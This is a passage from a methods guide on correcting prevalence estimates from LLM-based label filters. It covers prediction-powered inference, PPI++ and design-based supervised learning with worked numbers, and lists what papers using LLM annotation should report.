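*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects an estimate without using recall or specificity. People label a random sample, and the researcher counts each label as 1 or 0 and calculates

(average filter label over all items) − (average of filter label minus human label over the sample).

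The second part, called the rectifier, estimates how much the filter over-counts. Suppose people read 1,000 random questions and find 10 about attack. The filter marks 29 of the same 1,000, nine of them correctly, so it over-counts by 19 in 1,000, or 1.90%. Subtracting this from 2.88% gives an estimate of 0.98%, or 98 questions.

This is close to the truth, but the margin of error is wider than the human labels alone would give. The filter made 21 errors in a sample with only 10 members of the category, so its labels add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the filter's labels by a weight chosen automatically from the data. A weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased even if the filter is biased, and that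 with a suitable weight the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. In the running task, the best weight is about 0.31.

| How the researcher uses 1,000 human labels | Estimated attack questions | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 100 | ±59 |
| Random sample, filter at full weight | 98 | ±84 |
| Random sample, filter at weight 0.31 | 99 | ±50 |
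| All 288 marked questions and 712 unmarked ones | 90 or 104 | ±22 |

The last row is by far the most precise, and it requires a method that lets people read some items more often than others. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, called *design-based supervised learning*, which has four steps.

1. Choose items for people to label at random, and record each item's chance of selection, π. The chances can differ, but none can be zero.
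2. Train a simple statistical model to predict the human label from the filter's label and other features. The prediction *g* for an item must come from a version trained without that item.
3. Give every item the pseudo-label *g* + (*R*/π)(*Y* − *g*), where *Y* is the human label and *R* is 1 if a person read the item and 0 if not.
4. Use the pseudo-labels in the count, average or regression.

For simplicity, let *g* be the filter's own label. People read all 288 marked questions, so π is 1 and each pseudo-label equals the human label. They also read 712 of the 9,712 unmarked questions, so π is 7.3%. An attack question among those 712 gets a pseudo-label of 1/0.073, or about 13.6, because it also represents similar questions that nobody read. The estimate is 90 if people find no attack questions among the 712, and 104 if they find one.

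Pseudo-labels can also correct a subset score, because the researcher knows how each model answered every question. If people find no missed question, the calculation uses only the 90 real attack questions, and model B correctly leads by 60% to 50%. If they find one that A answered correctly and B didn't, it counts as 13.6 questions and puts A ahead by 57% to 52%. People need to read more unmarked questions before publishing a ranking that one question can reverse.

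In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of texts in a category on 17 real tasks, with 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation task, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and the share estimated from them alone was off by 9 percentage points. Their method, which combines the model's labels with the human ones, removed this bias. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the method reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a planning guide, gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs. If the model's labels are uninformative, the study needs as many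 human labels as it would without a model.

As Zhang and Martinez point out, both methods rely on how the researcher samples items for human labelling, whereas latent class models like theirs rely on assumptions about the model's errors. The guarantees fail if people read whichever items look interesting, if the human labels are wrong, or if the researcher applies the result to a benchmark outside the collection. Prediction-powered inference also assumes that nobody used the sampled items to build the filter, so items used to tune it don't count. Neither method corrects the filter's label for an item nobody read, so a subset published without people reading its items will still contain questions that don't belong.

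### Fewer false positives, more missed differences

Baumann and colleagues tested these corrections on their own hypotheses. When they replaced some model labels with human ones and made no other correction, the false positive rate stayed at 30% to 38%. A method called confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the items that the model probably got wrong, cut the rate to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of human and model labels. This is partly because a corrected interval includes the uncertainty about the model's errors, which makes it wider and more likely to include zero.

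Human labels alone did better on average than any correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, and even 100 kept false positives to around 10%. The blog post describes this as puzzling, because in theory the corrections should usually improve on human labels alone. It also describes a parallel study by Yang, Xu and others, in which design-based supervised learning began to help only at around 800 to 1,000 human labels. One possible reason is that the method must use the same few human labels to estimate how much weight to give the model. In the running task, giving the filter too much weight made the estimate worse than not using it.

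A researcher who wants to claim that two benchmarks differ should therefore use a corrected estimate or human labels alone, and accept that they may miss a small difference. Uncorrected model labels are more suitable for deciding where to look first, when people will check the result.

### What a paper should report

Readers can check a set of labels only if they know how the researchers produced them. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model and prompt tried, and the reasons for the final choice. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers should decide before the run what counts as an invalid output and how to handle it. For the "cyber" filter, a full report would include the following.

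| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The complete text, including the rubric, labelled examples and output format, and how many items shared a prompt |
| Model | The exact version, the settings and the date of the run |
| Missing labels | Refusals, invalid outputs and "unclear" labels for each benchmark, and how the researchers handled them |
| Gold set | How people chose the items and each item's chance of selection, how well the labellers agreed, and which items they used for tuning |
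| Errors | The four counts of right and wrong labels for each category (and for each benchmark if the paper compares them), so that readers can correct the totals themselves |
| Alternatives tried | For example, 288 questions marked with the final prompt, 287 to 307 with other wordings and orders, and 230 with another model |
| Data | The filter's raw output and any human label for every item |

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* notes that recording the model version and prompt can improve reproducibility. If the provider withdraws the model, the raw outputs are the only way to check what the model did.

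Baumann and colleagues also suggest a "multiverse analysis", which reports the result under every reasonable combination of model and prompt. The blog post questions whether anyone can define all the reasonable combinations, and running them would be expensive. At no extra cost, researchers can report the result for each combination they tried, which shows readers whether the conclusion depended on the choice of model and prompt.
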